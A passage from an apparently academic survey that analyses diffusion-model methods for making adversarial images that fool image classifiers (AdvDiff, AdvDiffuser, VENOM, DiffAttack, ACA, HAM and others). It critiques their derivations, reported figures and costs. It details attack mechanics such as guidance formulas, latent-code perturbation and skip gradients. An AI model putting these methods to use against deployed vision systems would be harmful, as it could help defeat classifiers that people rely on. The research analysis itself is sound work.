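The paper's ablation, which varies one setting at a time, supports this objection. Dai and colleagues report that guidance has little effect early in the reverse process because the target model cannot classify noisy inputs, and they suggest training a separate classifier as future work. Their ImageNet settings also list a range of (0, 0.2], which probably means that guidance acts only during the last fifth of the steps. So although the theory describes guidance along the whole path, in practice it works near the end, when the main shapes are already in place.

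Another remedy, which takes less work than training a new classifier, is to use the DDIM estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture. Huang and Tang do this in ScoreAdv when they attack face recognition systems, which compare two faces instead of choosing a label. They explain that the target model learned from clean images, so a denoised prediction reflects its behaviour better. The same reasoning applies to ordinary classifiers, but for those ScoreAdv takes the gradient at the noisy image, as AdvDiff does. Using $\hat x_0$ is also imperfect because early estimates are blurred averages of many possible pictures.

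There is also a gap between the derivation and the ImageNet experiments. The formula multiplies the gradient by $\sigma_t^2$, the variance of the fresh noise in each step. But the ImageNet runs use a latent diffusion model with the DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh noise. With $\sigma_t = 0$, the formula would shift nothing at all. For this sampler, Dai and colleagues change the noise prediction instead:

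$$\hat\epsilon_t = \tilde\epsilon_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; g_t$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the prediction after classifier-free guidance and $g_t$ is the target model's gradient, now taken at $x_t$. This has its own justification. A diffusion model's noise prediction, divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, estimates the gradient of the log-probability of noised images, and Bayes' rule says to add the gradient of $\log p_f$ to it. Dai and colleagues then note that the resulting shift is the gradient times a factor, and that their guidance scale can replace the factor. The direction of the shift still comes from the theory, but its size becomes a matter of tuning. The substitution of a clean-image classifier affects this version too.

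Even a perfect calculation would not prevent flipped labels, because nothing in the derivation distinguishes a classifier's mistake from a generator's. An exact sampler would give the same result as generating ordinary mushrooms until the target model labels one "acorn". Suppose the generator draws an acorn by mistake in one image out of 1,000, and the target model mistakes a mushroom for an acorn in one out of 10,000. Then about ten in eleven of the images labelled "acorn" would really show acorns. These rates are invented. In a small user study, Dai and colleagues found fewer flips with AdvDiff than with a GAN, but they also describe AdvDiff's images as combining features from the target label, which is a mild form of the same problem.

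### Taking PGD steps during denoising

Dai and colleagues argue against the earlier approach in *AdvDiffuser*, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe as the first study of natural adversarial examples made with diffusion models. After each denoising step, AdvDiffuser runs a short PGD attack that changes the image to raise the target model's loss on the correct label. The $L_2$ size of the change is limited to a fixed fraction of the noise scale at that step, so the limit shrinks as the image becomes clearer. Chen, Gao and colleagues set the fraction to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, and allowed up to 1 and 25 PGD iterations per step, respectively. The limit applies to each step separately, and the finished image can end up any distance from what it would have been without the attack.

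They expect later denoising to remove the conspicuous part of each change but leave enough to fool the target model. Dai and colleagues argue that PGD then has to make larger changes to compensate for what denoising removes, which lowers image quality.

The two methods are more alike than this criticism suggests. Both take gradients from a target model trained on clean images, and both make smaller changes as the noise falls. The important difference is that the PGD steps in AdvDiffuser keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient. A pixel that hardly affects the label therefore moves as far as one that matters a great deal, at least before the projection scales the whole change down. AdvDiff also keeps the sizes, so its changes concentrate where the target model is sensitive. This fits a comparison by Dai and colleagues, in which AdvDiff mainly changed the outline of a mushroom while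 AdvDiffuser altered textures much more, though this is a single example chosen by AdvDiff's developers. They also suggest that AdvDiffuser could use AdvDiff's gradient in place of the PGD steps.

The comparison leaves out AdvDiffuser's stopping rule. In its pseudocode, PGD stops as soon as the target model's top label is wrong. The top label is rarely correct on a very noisy image, so the early denoising steps probably include little or no attack. The rule may therefore avoid many of the uninformative gradients that affect AdvDiff.

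### Protecting the main object

If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, AdvDiffuser can leave its main object mostly alone and put the changes elsewhere. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from a classifier's gradients which regions of an image count most towards a given class. After scaling, the result is a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1. At every step, the attack mixes the photograph with the image under construction:

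$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{ref}} + (1-m) \odot \hat x_{t-1}$$

Here $x_{t-1}^{\text{ref}}$ is the photograph with this step's level of noise added, $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the image after the PGD attack, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays element by element. Little noise remains by the last steps, so the finished picture nearly matches the photograph wherever the mask equals 1. Without a reference photograph, the mask is zero everywhere and the attack generates the whole picture.

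The mask makes the attack harder in one respect, because it protects the regions that the target model uses to recognise the object. But because those regions are copied from a photograph, an image of a mushroom still shows a mushroom. However, the mask protects the object only where the target model attends to it. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, Grad-CAM may protect some of the water and leave part of the boat unprotected.

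ScoreAdv combines this kind of mixing with AdvDiff's guidance formula and noise update, but gets the mask from ScoreCAM. A classifier's inner layers produce many maps of where particular features occur. ScoreCAM uses each map in turn to hide parts of the photograph, and gives the map more weight if the correct class keeps a high score. ScoreCAM needs no gradients, which Huang and Tang regard as an advantage because Grad-CAM's gradients can vanish or be unstable.

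The ScoreAdv paper compares three methods of making the mask, with everything else unchanged. With Grad-CAM, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 in 92.6% of cases and had an FID of 56.8. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, gave 93.1% and 54.6, and ScoreCAM gave 97.6% and 44.9. Switching from Grad-CAM to ScoreCAM therefore improved both success and image quality, whereas raising the guidance scale or guiding more of the steps improved success but reduced quality.

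### Pushing only when necessary

Every pass of AdvDiff keeps adding gradients even after the target model outputs the wrong label, $y_a$. The shift gets smaller as the probability of $y_a$ approaches 1, but an attack can succeed long before that, since with 1,000 classes a label with a probability of 0.3 may already rank first. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) therefore adds a switch. After a denoising step, VENOM decodes the latent code into pixels and runs the target model on them. Guidance turns off if the model already outputs $y_a$, and turns on again if further denoising brings back a different label. After two failed passes, VENOM stops using the switch and keeps guidance on throughout the later passes.

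VENOM also adds momentum, averaging the current gradient $g_t$ with earlier ones:

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad z_{t-1}^* = z_{t-1} + s\, v_t$$

The steps count down from $T$, so $v_{t+1}$ is the average from the step before. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that gave the best FID, the newest gradient generally makes up half of the average and the one before it a quarter. Averaging smooths out changes in the gradient's direction between steps. Unlike AdvDiff's derived formula, the update contains no $\sigma_t^2$, so the size of the push doesn't depend on the noise level.

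Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested the two additions separately. Without either, the FID was 36.1. Momentum alone lowered it to 32.5, the switch alone to 15.1, and both together to 14.5. White-box success stayed between 98.8% and 99.8% in all four cases. Nearly all the quality improvement came from the switch, which suggests that much of the damage in simpler versions comes from guidance that the attack no longer needs. With the switch, however, an image may end up only just on the wrong side of the target model's boundary.

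The VENOM paper describes its attack as the first of this type to control its strength dynamically, although AdvDiffuser's early stop already did something similar. VENOM's switch suits targeted attacks better because it checks for one particular wrong label. VENOM also runs on Stable Diffusion and accepts a text prompt, so an attacker can describe the scene as well as the class. If the attacker doesn't specify a wrong label, VENOM chooses the one to which the target model gives the highest probability, which is usually the easiest to reach.

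### Looking for the most probable image

The attacks so far treat the diffusion model as a source of realistic pictures and add a push from outside. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DiffAdvMAP*, argue that this limits how natural the results can look, and that each earlier attack suits only particular conditions. They start from the posterior, the distribution of images that remains after combining what the diffusion model knows about real pictures with the attacker's requirements. "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, which means choosing the most probable member of that distribution. If $c$ stands for the requirements, the general rule is

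$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \big[\log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x)\big]$$

The first term favours images that are likely under the diffusion model, and the second favours images that meet the requirements. In DiffAdvMAP, these requirements are an adversarial constraint, which makes the target model misclassify the image, and a reconstruction constraint, which adapts the attack to different scenarios. Pan and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that earlier methods used the diffusion model's existing knowledge too simply, and that theirs takes full account of how this knowledge relates to the attacker's goal.

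AdvDiff's derivation begins with the same two terms, so the change is smaller than it may seem. Attacks differ in how they approximate the posterior, and in whether they sample from it at random or search for its peak. Random sampling gives varied images, while searching for the peak tends to favour typical ones. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) examined a popular guidance method, used for tasks such as restoring damaged pictures, that its developers had presented as random sampling from a posterior. On ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the method behaved more like a search for the most probable image. That study didn't involve attacks, but adversarial guidance uses related approximations, so an attack derived as random sampling may not work that way in practice.

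Pan and colleagues report that their attack, DiffAdvMAP, had a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer on ImageNet than the attacks they compared it with, though it did not necessarily come first on each measure.

### White-box success and image quality

With full access to the target model, guided generation nearly always fools it. Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 99.8% of cases, and WideResNet50-2, a wider network of the same type, in 99.9%. AdvDiffuser reached 95.4% and 94.6% on the same two networks. On MNIST, where the digits leave less room for change, AdvDiff's rates were 94.2% and 92.1% against two ordinary classifiers, slightly below those of norm-bounded attacks.

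The methods differ more clearly in image quality. Unattacked samples from the same latent diffusion model had an FID of 12.3, compared with 16.2 for AdvDiff, 22.8 for its untargeted version and 26.8 for AdvDiffuser. Precision fell from 0.94 to 0.90 with AdvDiff and to 0.70 with AdvDiffuser. The GAN attack with BigGAN had an FID of 25.4, much worse than AdvDiff's, but BigGAN's unattacked images already had an FID of 19.3. AdvDiff and the BigGAN attack each worsened their generator's FID by just under a third, so part of AdvDiff's advantage over GANs in this comparison comes from a better generator and not from an attack that degrades images less.

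Dai and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser for these tests. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues later reran both attacks, using Stable Diffusion and the DDIM sampler for every method, and got the opposite ranking on FID.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success, Dai and colleagues | FID, Dai and colleagues | Success, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | FID, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
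| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 16.2 | 98.8% | 34.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 26.8 | 31.4% | 21.3 |
| VENOM | – | – | 99.2% | 14.5 |

The two FID columns use different reference sets, because Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues compared the attack images with images from the same model without guidance. VENOM's 14.5 therefore can't be compared with AdvDiff's 16.2. But within each column, the researchers' own attack did better than the rivals they had rebuilt. AdvDiffuser's success rate fell especially far, perhaps because an attack designed for pixels needs different settings when it runs on a compressed latent code.

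The second test also had a high baseline. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated one group of images for each ImageNet label and dropped labels that confused Stable Diffusion, such as "drake", which left 466 of the 1,000 labels. Even then, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 72% of the images made without an attack. AdvDiffuser is untargeted, so its 31.4% success rate is barely above that 28% baseline error rate. The team also judged nearly half of AdvDiffuser's images to be invalid and found strong distortions in some of AdvDiff's. VENOM's lead over AdvDiff in white-box success is about nine images out of 2,330.

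Chen, Gao and colleagues used generated faces to attack the adversarially trained gender classifier that Song and colleagues had used in 2018. They report a success rate of 99.1% for AdvDiffuser and 91.1% for the GAN. The 91.1% is the same figure that Song and colleagues obtained after crowd workers had checked the labels, so the comparison is fair only if people checked the new faces in the same way. AdvDiffuser's FID was 8.4, compared with 15.6 for the GAN.

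ScoreAdv's results are close to those of competing attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Huang and Tang report white-box success of 97.6% against ResNet-50, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff and 91.4% for AdvDiffuser. AdvDiff did slightly better against the transformer ViT-B, with 90.1% to ScoreAdv's 88.7%. ScoreAdv's FID of 44.9 is barely better than AdvDiffuser's 45.4, and the table of quality scores omits AdvDiff, the method most similar to ScoreAdv. FID tends to be higher with small sets of images, which may be why these values are so far above Dai and colleagues'. In another comparison, which included VENOM and *NatADiff* (2025), all the diffusion attacks fooled ResNet-50 between 96.2% and 98.6% of the time, rates so high that they are little help in judging which attack is best.

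### What AdvDiff's similarity scores compare

Dai and colleagues also report an LPIPS of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.96 for AdvDiff, which would mean that its images are almost identical to some reference images. But AdvDiff generates images from scratch, and the paper doesn't identify the reference images. If they are the unguided images generated from the same starting noise, the scores show that guidance changes the images very little, but they don't show that the images are realistic.

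The same table's entry for AutoAttack, a standard combination of norm-bounded attacks, makes this reading less certain. Its SSIM is only 0.21, although the attack may not change any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. Even on a completely flat patch, where SSIM is most sensitive, random changes of 8 up or down would give a score of about 0.48 with the usual constants, and real photographs should score higher. So either the score compared AutoAttack's output with an image other than the one it had altered, or the calculation differed in some other way.

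Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues do state that their reference is the unguided image. Compared with it, AdvDiff's images had an LPIPS of 0.076 and an SSIM of 0.85, and VENOM's had 0.058 and 0.88. These figures support the view that guidance usually changes the image modestly, though more than Dai and colleagues' scores suggest.

Their tests with reference photographs raise a similar doubt. VENOM fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of those photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.14. AdvDiff had an LPIPS of 0.71 and an SSIM of 0.23, scores that normally indicate two quite different pictures, yet Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues describe the results of all the attacks as almost identical to the originals.

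### Time

Each guided denoising step requires an extra pass through the target model and a gradient calculation. Dai and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per image for AdvDiff, 38.6 for AdvDiffuser and 28.2 for DiffAttack, while AutoAttack took half a second. AdvDiffuser's repeated PGD iterations probably account for much of its extra time. The GAN attacks took 10.4 and 11.2 seconds in the same table, so AdvDiff was the fastest unrestricted attack there, but Dai and colleagues list being slower than GAN-based attacks as one of its limitations. For faces, Chen, Gao and colleagues measured 12.8 seconds for AdvDiffuser and 23.6 for the GAN. Huang and Tang give no times for ScoreAdv, but its settings of 1,000 denoising steps and three passes require up to 3,000 steps per image, three times as many as AdvDiff on ImageNet.

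## How is an existing photograph altered through its latent code?

To alter a particular photograph, an attacker first uses DDIM inversion to find a latent code from which the diffusion model can rebuild it. The attacker then changes the code slightly and denoises it. With the right change, the resulting picture looks much like the original, but the surrogate misclassifies it. DiffAttack and Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), both from 2023, established this approach. They differ in how far they run the inversion and how they compute the change. Most later methods try to fix a weakness in one or both of them.

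### DiffAttack's three losses

Chen and colleagues describe their attack as a special kind of image editing. DiffAttack takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and runs Stable Diffusion with 20 DDIM steps. The autoencoder compresses the photograph into a grid of 28 by 28 cells with four numbers each, so the attack has 3,136 numbers to adjust instead of 150,528. DDIM inversion then takes this compressed image only 5 steps up the 20-step path, to a partly noised code $x_t$. The attack keeps one copy of this code unchanged and repeats the following cycle 30 times on the other:

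1. Denoise the code for 5 steps, with the name of the correct class as the prompt, and decode the result into a picture $x'$.
2. Compute three losses from the surrogate's output and from the attention maps that the denoising network produced on the way.
3. Carry the gradient of their weighted sum back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the code.
4. Move the code a little in the direction that lowers the sum, using AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01.

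The sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

The three weights say little about which loss matters most, because the losses have very different scales.

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$, is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label, so it falls as that probability falls.

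The second loss uses the cross-attention maps for the prompt, which are normally strongest where the named object appears. DiffAttack averages the maps over all the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{Average}(\mathrm{Cross}(x_t, t, C))\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt. When the variance is low, attention spreads evenly over the picture and the diffusion model no longer associates the word with the object. Chen and colleagues added this loss to help the image fool classifiers other than the surrogate.

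The third loss keeps the layout of the photograph. It uses self-attention, which has the same formula as cross-attention except that queries, keys and values all come from the image. A self-attention map therefore records how strongly each location matches every other location, and it follows the structure of a picture more than its colours. If $S_t$ is the map for the altered code and $S_{t(\text{fix})}$ the map for the unchanged copy, the loss is

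$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \lVert S_t - S_{t(\text{fix})}\rVert_2^2$$

The cross-attention loss makes the attack slightly weaker and the FID slightly worse. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the loss raised the surrogate's accuracy on the attacked images from 10.9% to 13.9% and the FID from 61.6 to 62.3. When Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and changed the pixels directly, by at most 16 out of 255, the FID was 69.2. Working through the diffusion model therefore improved image quality in this test, even though it removes the pixel limit.

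Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt, instead of the latent code. This fooled the surrogate about as often and gave a better FID of 58.8, but the images rarely fooled other classifiers. The researchers think the text affects the meaning of the whole picture and gives the attack little control over local areas.

In another trial, they turned the cross-attention map into a mask and restored the original background outside it. The FID improved to about 59, and the lettering on a hot-air balloon survived better, but a mask with hard edges tended to leave blocky patches. The attack also weakened. The surrogate now classified about 18% of the images correctly, and success against other classifiers fell much further. Altering the background evidently helps these attacks, perhaps because classifiers use it to recognise the object.

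### How far to run the inversion

Running the inversion further lets the attack change the picture more, because a change to a noisier code influences more denoising steps, but it also makes unwanted changes more likely. Early denoising steps set the layout and main shapes of a picture, and later ones fill in the details. DiffAttack therefore alters the code when only the last quarter of the denoising remains. Under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the photograph still has a weight of more than 0.8 in the noised mixture at that point, compared with about 0.07 at the noisy end.

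Chen and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Inversion steps (of 20) | Self-attention loss | Corrected reconstruction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | 97.9 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 |

The untouched photographs have an FID of 57.8 against the same reference set, so an attack is unlikely to do much better. FID improves by 35.6 points between the first row and the last, and halving the inversion accounts for 31.2 of them. The self-attention loss and the corrected reconstruction (null-text optimisation, which ACA also uses) help much less.

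The fraction of the path that inversion covers matters more than the number of inversion steps. When Chen and colleagues kept 5 inversion steps but shortened the whole path to 10 steps, the code again reached the halfway point, and the structure of the picture changed completely.

These safeguards also weaken the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing them raised the FID from 63.9 to 96.2 but made the images considerably better at fooling other classifiers. Some photographs come out badly distorted even with the safeguards, and for these Chen and colleagues recommend a shorter inversion. An attacker can easily make that adjustment, but a fair comparison would have to let competing attacks adjust their settings for each image too.

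### Null-text optimisation in ACA

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (ACA), by Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), instead runs all 50 steps of its inversion and changes the code at the noisy end, so that the attack can change shape, texture and colour together. (Jianqi Chen, who led DiffAttack, is a different researcher.)

DDIM inversion introduces a slight error at every step, and classifier-free guidance magnifies it, especially at Stable Diffusion's default scale of $w = 7.5$. Over 50 steps, these errors add up and the rebuilt photograph drifts from the original.

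Null-text optimisation, a technique of Mokady and colleagues from image editing, corrects the drift by adjusting the blank prompt that guidance compares with the real one. It first runs the inversion with $w = 1$, where guidance magnifies nothing, and stores the codes $z_0^*, \dots, z_T^*$ along the way. It then denoises from the top with $w = 7.5$. At each step it adjusts $\varnothing_t$, the list of numbers that stands for the blank prompt at that step, so that the sampler lands as close as possible to the stored code:

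$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \lVert z_{t-1}^* - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, t, C, \varnothing_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the code that the corrected path has reached so far. ACA takes 10 gradient steps on $\varnothing_t$ at each of the 50 denoising steps, keeping the network's weights and the prompt $C$ fixed. The prompt is a caption of the photograph written by BLIP-2, a program that describes images.

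The rebuilt pictures are very close to the originals by most measures. Chen, Li and colleagues found that the average error rate of ten classifiers rose only from 6.83% to 7.36%, and that TReS, a no-reference quality score, fell from 82.0 to 81.8. But null-text optimisation corrects only the denoising path of the unaltered photograph. Once the attack changes the starting code, denoising follows a different path, and the stored corrections may work less well.

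### The skip gradient

With the corrections fixed, ACA looks for a change $\delta$ to the noisy code $z_T$ that raises the following quantity:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}}\big(F(\bar z_0), y\big) - 0.1\, L_{\text{mse}}(\bar z_0, z_0)$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\text{ce}}$ grows as the surrogate $F$ assigns less probability to the correct label $y$, and the mean squared error $L_{\text{mse}}$ penalises distance from the original. Chen, Li and colleagues leave the autoencoder out of their formulas, so $\bar z_0$ stands for the finished picture.

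To improve $\delta$, the attack needs to know how $L$ responds to each value of $z_T$. By the chain rule, that derivative passes through every denoising step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \bar z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

DiffAttack can calculate this gradient through 5 steps, but storing the intermediate results of 50 steps exhausts the graphics card's memory. ACA's solution, the skip gradient, starts from the formula that noises an image in one jump, $z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon$. Solving for $z_0$ gives $z_0 = (z_T - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. If the noise $\epsilon$ is a constant, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_T$ is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, or about 14.58 at the last step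 of Stable Diffusion's schedule. Chen, Li and colleagues call this number $\rho$ and use it in place of the chain of derivatives through the denoiser. The attack still runs all 50 denoising steps to produce the picture, but it doesn't have to store their intermediate results.

The value 14.58 turns out to make no difference. ACA updates the code with

$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T} L}{\lVert \nabla_{z_T} L\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_k)\big)$$

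where $g_k$ is a running sum of gradients that starts at zero, $\mu = 1$ is its momentum factor and $\eta = 0.04$ the step size. Write $G$ for the gradient at the finished picture, $\partial L/\partial \bar z_0$. With the skip gradient, $\nabla_{z_T} L = \rho\, G$, and for any positive $\rho$

$$\frac{\rho\, G}{\lVert \rho\, G\rVert_1} = \frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_1}$$

Any positive value of $\rho$ would produce the same image, because the normalisation removes $\rho$ before the gradient enters the running sum, and the sign function would discard a common positive factor anyway. ACA therefore performs the MI-FGSM attack, but it computes the gradient at the finished image and applies its direction, value by value, to the noise at the start of denoising. AdvDiff takes the same shortcut when it updates its starting noise.

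The shortcut ignores that the predicted noise changes when the code changes. For a picture with a single value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best noise prediction is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z_t$, and DDIM with many small steps returns the starting value unchanged. The true derivative is therefore 1, and the shortcut's 14.58 is nearly fifteen times too large. This error is harmless in ACA because the factor cancels.

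An error in direction would not cancel. A real denoiser takes the whole code as input at every step, so one noise value affects many parts of the picture. Suppose $L$ rises by 1 for each unit added to the first image value and by 0.5 for each unit added to the second. Suppose too that adding one unit to the first noise value raises the first image value by 0.5 but lowers the second by 2. Adding that unit changes $L$ by $0.5 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The noise value should therefore be lowered to raise $L$, but following the skip gradient raises it.

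Such mistakes can't be too common, because ACA fooled each of the four networks used as its surrogate between 87.7% and 93.1% of the time. On all four, however, several older attacks that change only colours or textures succeeded more often. An inexact gradient and the tight limit on how far ACA can move the code may each explain part of the gap.

### A limit on the code instead of the pixels

ACA limits how far the noise code can change, and is "unrestricted" only in that no fixed limit applies to the pixels. The projection $\Pi_\kappa$ keeps every value of $\delta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the same kind of $L_\infty$ box that PGD uses on pixels. The values of the noise code have a standard deviation of about 1, so each one can move by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. ACA takes ten steps of 0.04, and a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit on the third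 step.

DiffAttack sets no explicit limit on how far each value in the latent code can move, but its optimiser imposes an approximate one. AdamW usually moves each value by no more than about its learning rate in one iteration, so 30 iterations at 0.01 rarely change a value by much more than 0.3. When Chen and colleagues adapted DiffAttack to targeted attacks, it made VGG-19 output the chosen label in 61.4% of cases, with an FID of 74.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased success to 99.8%, but also raised the FID to 147.2. Limiting the change to the code clearly limits the damage to the picture, although no formula relates the two.

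For ACA, Chen, Li and colleagues assume that a very small $\delta$ keeps the content of the picture consistent. Their results only partly support this, because the main subject changed in some of their examples. They attribute those changes to captions that described the photograph badly. Limiting each coordinate of $\delta$ to 0.1 is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because $\delta$ is added to pure noise, and 50 denoising steps can turn a small difference into a large one.

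ACA also has to keep the decoded image's pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping out-of-range values would give them a gradient of zero, so ACA uses a steep but smooth function that lets values exceed the range by no more than about 0.0001. In the paper's ablation, both this function and the momentum made the attack stronger against other classifiers.

### Attractive pictures that differ from the original

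ACA's images scored higher than the original photographs on no-reference image-quality metrics. NIMA-AVA rose from 5.15 to 5.54 and TReS from 82.0 to 85.1. Reconstruction alone barely changed either score, so the rise came from the attack. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that changing the code has an effect similar to retouching, which tends to raise these scores because the metrics were trained on collections that include retouched pictures.

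But these scores don't measure similarity to the original photograph, on which ACA does badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, reran ACA with four surrogates and obtained LPIPS values between 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues published lower values for DiffAttack, between 0.13 and 0.15. Neither paper explains the difference, but it is much smaller than the gap between the two attacks. An ACA image is often an attractive picture of something similar, while a DiffAttack image is recognisably the same photograph. Inversion depth is the most likely reason, though the two attacks differ in other ways too.

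### Time and memory

Chen and colleagues found that DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds and 14,083 megabytes of memory per image on one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.2 seconds and 302 megabytes for MI-FGSM. The diffusion model is a large network, and the gradient has to pass through several copies of it. The researchers note that these time and memory requirements could rule out the attack on small devices or against systems that respond in real time. PerC-AL, an older attack that hides its changes in colour, was slower at 44.8 seconds but needed only 197 megabytes.

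ACA is much slower, taking 125 seconds per image even on a more powerful A100 card, because it runs more steps. Null-text optimisation takes 500 gradient steps and the attack takes 500 denoising steps (50 in each of 10 iterations), so each accounts for about half the time. DiffAttack's 30 cycles of 5 steps total 150. Chen, Li and colleagues estimate that samplers needing a twentieth of the steps could bring ACA close to 6 seconds per image. They didn't test this, and a sampler with very few steps would need its own accurate inversion.

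### HAM: attacking at every step

DiffAttack and ACA change one code and then let denoising run without further correction. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits diffusion models badly, since these models build a picture gradually. They compared the noise predictions for altered and unaltered codes, and found that in single-code attacks the two drifted further and further apart. Their own attack, HAM (Hierarchical Attacks with Manifold Awareness), changes the code at every step on the way down. It inverts the photograph through 12 of 30 steps, and then at each of those 12 levels it does the following:

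1. Denoise the current code to a finished picture as a trial run, and compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to that code.
2. Add the gradient to 0.9 times the running sum from the step before.
3. Remove the part of the sum that points along the predicted noise.
4. Move every value of the code a short distance according to the sign of what remains.
5. Rescale the altered code so that its overall statistics match those of the clean code at the same level.
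6. Take one real denoising step.

If $n$ is the predicted noise and $g$ the running sum, step 3 computes

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g\cdot n}{\lVert n\rVert^2}\,n$$

The projection is meant to keep the attack from interfering with the direction in which the model removes noise. But step 4 then keeps only the signs of $g_\perp$, which generally brings back some of the removed direction, so the projection is at best approximate. For example, $g_\perp = (2, -1)$ is perpendicular to $n = (1, 2)$, but the vector of its signs, $(1, -1)$, is not.

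The move in step 4 starts at 0.035 and shrinks as the noise falls, because a change that disappears in a noisy code could be conspicuous in a nearly clean one. Step 5 comes from style transfer. For the altered code $\hat z_t$ and the clean code $z_t^*$, it sets

$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z_t^*) + \sigma(z_t^*)\odot\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel. This costs almost nothing and keeps the code within the range that the denoising network expects. However, Stable Diffusion's code has four channels, so the correction fixes only eight numbers at each level. A code can match all eight and still lead to a quite different picture.

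HAM also uses no text prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that an ambiguous caption misdirects denoising, which is consistent with ACA's trouble with poor captions. Instead of using cross-attention with the text, HAM passes the image features through the self-attention layer a second time, which requires no retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, the first pass establishes the overall structure and the second uses it to repair local details.

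Their ablation, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, started from a version that attacked at every step but used ordinary guidance with a prompt. Its FID was 69.7, worse than DiffAttack's 62.9, so attacking at every step does not improve image quality on its own, and the extra safeguards have to compensate. Replacing the prompt with double self-attention lowered the FID to 62.9 but didn't help the images fool other classifiers. Adding momentum and projection together helped them do so, and matching statistics improved both this ability and the FID. The full method had an FID of 61.9.

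Wang and colleagues report the following results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The inversion depth column lists each attack's standard setting.

| Attack | Inversion depth | White-box success | FID | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 50 of 50 steps | 81.4% | 71.2 | 0.725 | over 200 |
| DiffAttack | 5 of 20 steps | 96.4% | 62.9 | 0.237 | 29.9 |
| HAM | 12 of 30 steps | 95.2% | 61.9 | 0.197 | 21.6 |

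HAM inverts further than DiffAttack yet stays closer to the original, so closeness doesn't depend on inversion depth alone. Its improvement in FID is small. Wang and colleagues report 1.0 to 1.2 points, but this holds for only three of their four surrogates. With Inception-v3, HAM's FID was worse, at 64.7 compared with DiffAttack's 62.2. HAM also fooled Inception-v3 far more often, 98.0% of the time compared with 74.9%, which may partly explain its higher FID. LPIPS improved with all four surrogates, by 7% to 17%.

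HAM is fast even though it runs a complete trial at every level, because the trials get shorter as the noise falls, from 12 steps down to 1. The trials take 78 steps, and the 12 real steps bring the total to 90, fewer than DiffAttack's 150. HAM also saves time by leaving out the prompt, because ordinary guidance needs two predictions at every step.

### TRAIL: changing the network

The attacks described so far do not change the diffusion model's weights. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness. A pretrained model reproduces the distribution of natural photographs, but the attacker wants natural pictures that also contain features that mislead classifiers. An unmodified model may therefore remove some of the changes that the attack depends on.

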